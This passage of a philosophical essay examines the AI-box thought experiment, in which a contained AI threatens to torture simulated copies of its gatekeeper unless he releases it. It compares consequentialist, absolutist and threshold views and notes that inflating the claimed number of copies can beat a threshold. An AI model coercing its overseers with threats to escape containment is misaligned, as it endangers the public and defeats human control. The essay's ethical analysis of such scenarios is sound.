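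Gewirth also wants Abrams to try to save the city. He distinguishes an abstract absolutist, who cares only about not doing wrong himself, from a concrete absolutist, who looks for every way to prevent the disaster without violating the right. Abrams should expect that the terrorists may break their word or make further demands, and the authorities should negotiate with them while searching for the weapons. Pomona College's *Gewirth on Absolute Rights* (2022) suggests that if all this failed, a concrete absolutist would still tell Abrams to refuse. Dave could similarly refuse to release the AI while doing everything else he can for the copies, such as cutting the power before the torture has gone on for long.

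### When enough victims override the rule

A consequentialist, who judges acts by their results, can agree that the AI would deserve the blame and still say that Dave should prevent the torture if he can, because a copy's pain is the same whoever is responsible for it. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Handout 13 Williams, “A Critique of Utilitarianism”* asks whether our reasons to give to famine relief depend on whether drought or government corruption caused the famine. It also suggests how a consequentialist could explain why people judge Jim and Pedro differently. If Jim refuses, his act may be as wrong as Pedro's, but he deserves less blame because his motives are better. A consequentialist could say the same about a gatekeeper who refused when N × T exceeded L.

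Gewirth reports Philippa Foot's warning that, if we think this way, anyone who wants us to do something wrong could threaten to do something worse. One of Armstrong's readers described the AI as a hostage-taker with a factory for making more hostages. Dave can protect himself from this pressure by having an absolute rule, but he must then keep to it however many people suffer.

Many people prefer a threshold view, which forbids certain acts even when they would prevent somewhat greater harm, but permits them to prevent a catastrophe. In an essay in Nino's collection, H. L. A. Hart notes that even the philosopher Robert Nozick, who based morality almost entirely on individual rights, may have allowed an exception for avoiding catastrophe. The European Convention on Human Rights, by contrast, allows no exceptions to its ban on torture. *A Utilitarian Account of Article 3 ECHR* observes that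 utilitarians struggle to justify such a ban, because they can always imagine an emergency extreme enough to make torture seem worthwhile.

Suppose Dave thinks he may release a dangerous AI only to prevent at least a thousand times as much harm as it would do. If L is 100,000 units and he believes the AI completely, he should refuse until it threatens 100 million copies. A consequentialist would release the AI if it threatened a million copies and Dave would not, but both would release it if it threatened a billion. An AI that Dave refuses at a million copies can therefore get past his threshold by threatening a hundred times as many. A single copy can also decide the matter, since he must refuse at 99,999,999 but may release the AI at 100 million. A defender can reply that the threshold is vague, like the line between being bald and not being bald.

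The threshold protects Dave better if he may break the rule only when the catastrophe is nearly certain. An AI that can offer only text on a screen would then never give him enough reason to release it, however many copies it claimed to have. He would also refuse if the AI really had a billion copies but couldn't prove it.

These views disagree more sharply if the AI demands that Dave do something terrible with his own hands. Suppose it says it will torture the copies unless he tortures a colleague to death:

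| View | The AI demands its release | The AI demands that Dave torture a colleague to death |
|---|---|---|
| Consequentialist | Release it if N × T > L | Do it if this would prevent more suffering overall |
| Williams | No formula, but it matters what Dave himself would be doing | No formula, but Dave would be the torturer |
| Gewirth | Depends on how gravely release would endanger other people's rights | Refuse, however many copies there are |
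| Threshold | Release it only to prevent far more harm than L | Refuse unless the number of copies is enormous |

The threat to the gatekeeper creates a problem for any strict rule against releasing the AI. If Dave knows there are a million copies of him and follows the indifference principle, he has only about a one-in-a-million chance of being the person whose answer releases anything. A rule that allowed such a small risk would seem to let him say yes, but one that forbade it would also forbid him to let a technician repair the machine. A defender could reply that the rule concerns what Dave is trying to do. Someone who types the release command is trying to release the AI, even if he turns out to be a copy and nothing happens.

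### The people who have no say

Unlike Jim, Dave has the job of keeping the AI contained, and other people depend on him to do it. One reader argued that he must already have committed himself, morally or by contract, to not letting the AI manipulate him into bypassing its safeguards. If he releases the AI, he endangers billions of people without their consent, and most of them don't know it exists. A bank guard may hand over his own wallet to save a hostage, but he has less right to hand over the customers' savings, and Dave would be risking other people's lives rather than their money.

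His role also limits what he may decide alone. If the laboratory allowed him to release the AI only after others had approved, releasing it without their approval would exceed his authority even if he was right about N, T and L. He could report the threat to the people with that authority. The AI might then threaten them too, but they could examine the hardware and question the AI's claims, and the decision would not be left to one frightened man at the terminal.

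The copies didn't agree to any of this either, and they have a special claim on Dave and his colleagues. A company that builds a dangerous machine owes more to the people it injures than a passer-by does. The laboratory could have given the AI less computing power or kept it from learning so much about its gatekeeper. These failures give Dave a strong reason to help the copies, but they don't entitle him to shift the harm onto people who had no part in building the AI.

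One reader suggested that, if the copies matter morally, they should also "get a vote". They have no vote under the threat to the copies, but they have a vote of a kind under the threat to the gatekeeper. If Dave refuses because he would rather risk torture than endanger the world, the copies that think as he does have made the same choice for the same reason. They have accepted a sacrifice, whereas the people outside would have no choice about the danger if he released the AI. But a copy makes this choice without knowing for certain who he is, and he can't change his mind after the first day of torture.

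Dave might also question whether he should add up the suffering of separate people. Hart describes a modern criticism of utilitarianism, that nobody experiences the total of many people's happiness or suffering. No copy would suffer for more than a thousand years, even though the total is three billion. But comparing people one at a time doesn't always favour refusal. If L is 100,000 units, spread as an equal risk over eight billion people, each of them faces one chance in 80,000 of something as bad as one copy's torture. A copy that the AI is certain to torture has a far stronger complaint than any of them, so on this comparison Dave should release the AI to save even one copy, although adding up the harms would favour refusal. If the AI would instead torture everyone outside, each of them would have as strong a complaint as the copy.

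The laboratory could address part of the consent problem before anyone talks to the AI. It could announce that its gatekeepers will refuse all threats, and appoint only people who accept that they may find themselves at a simulated terminal. Dave would then have volunteered for that risk, and every copy would remember volunteering. But if personal identity depends on the body, the copies never volunteered, because they didn't exist when Dave took the job.
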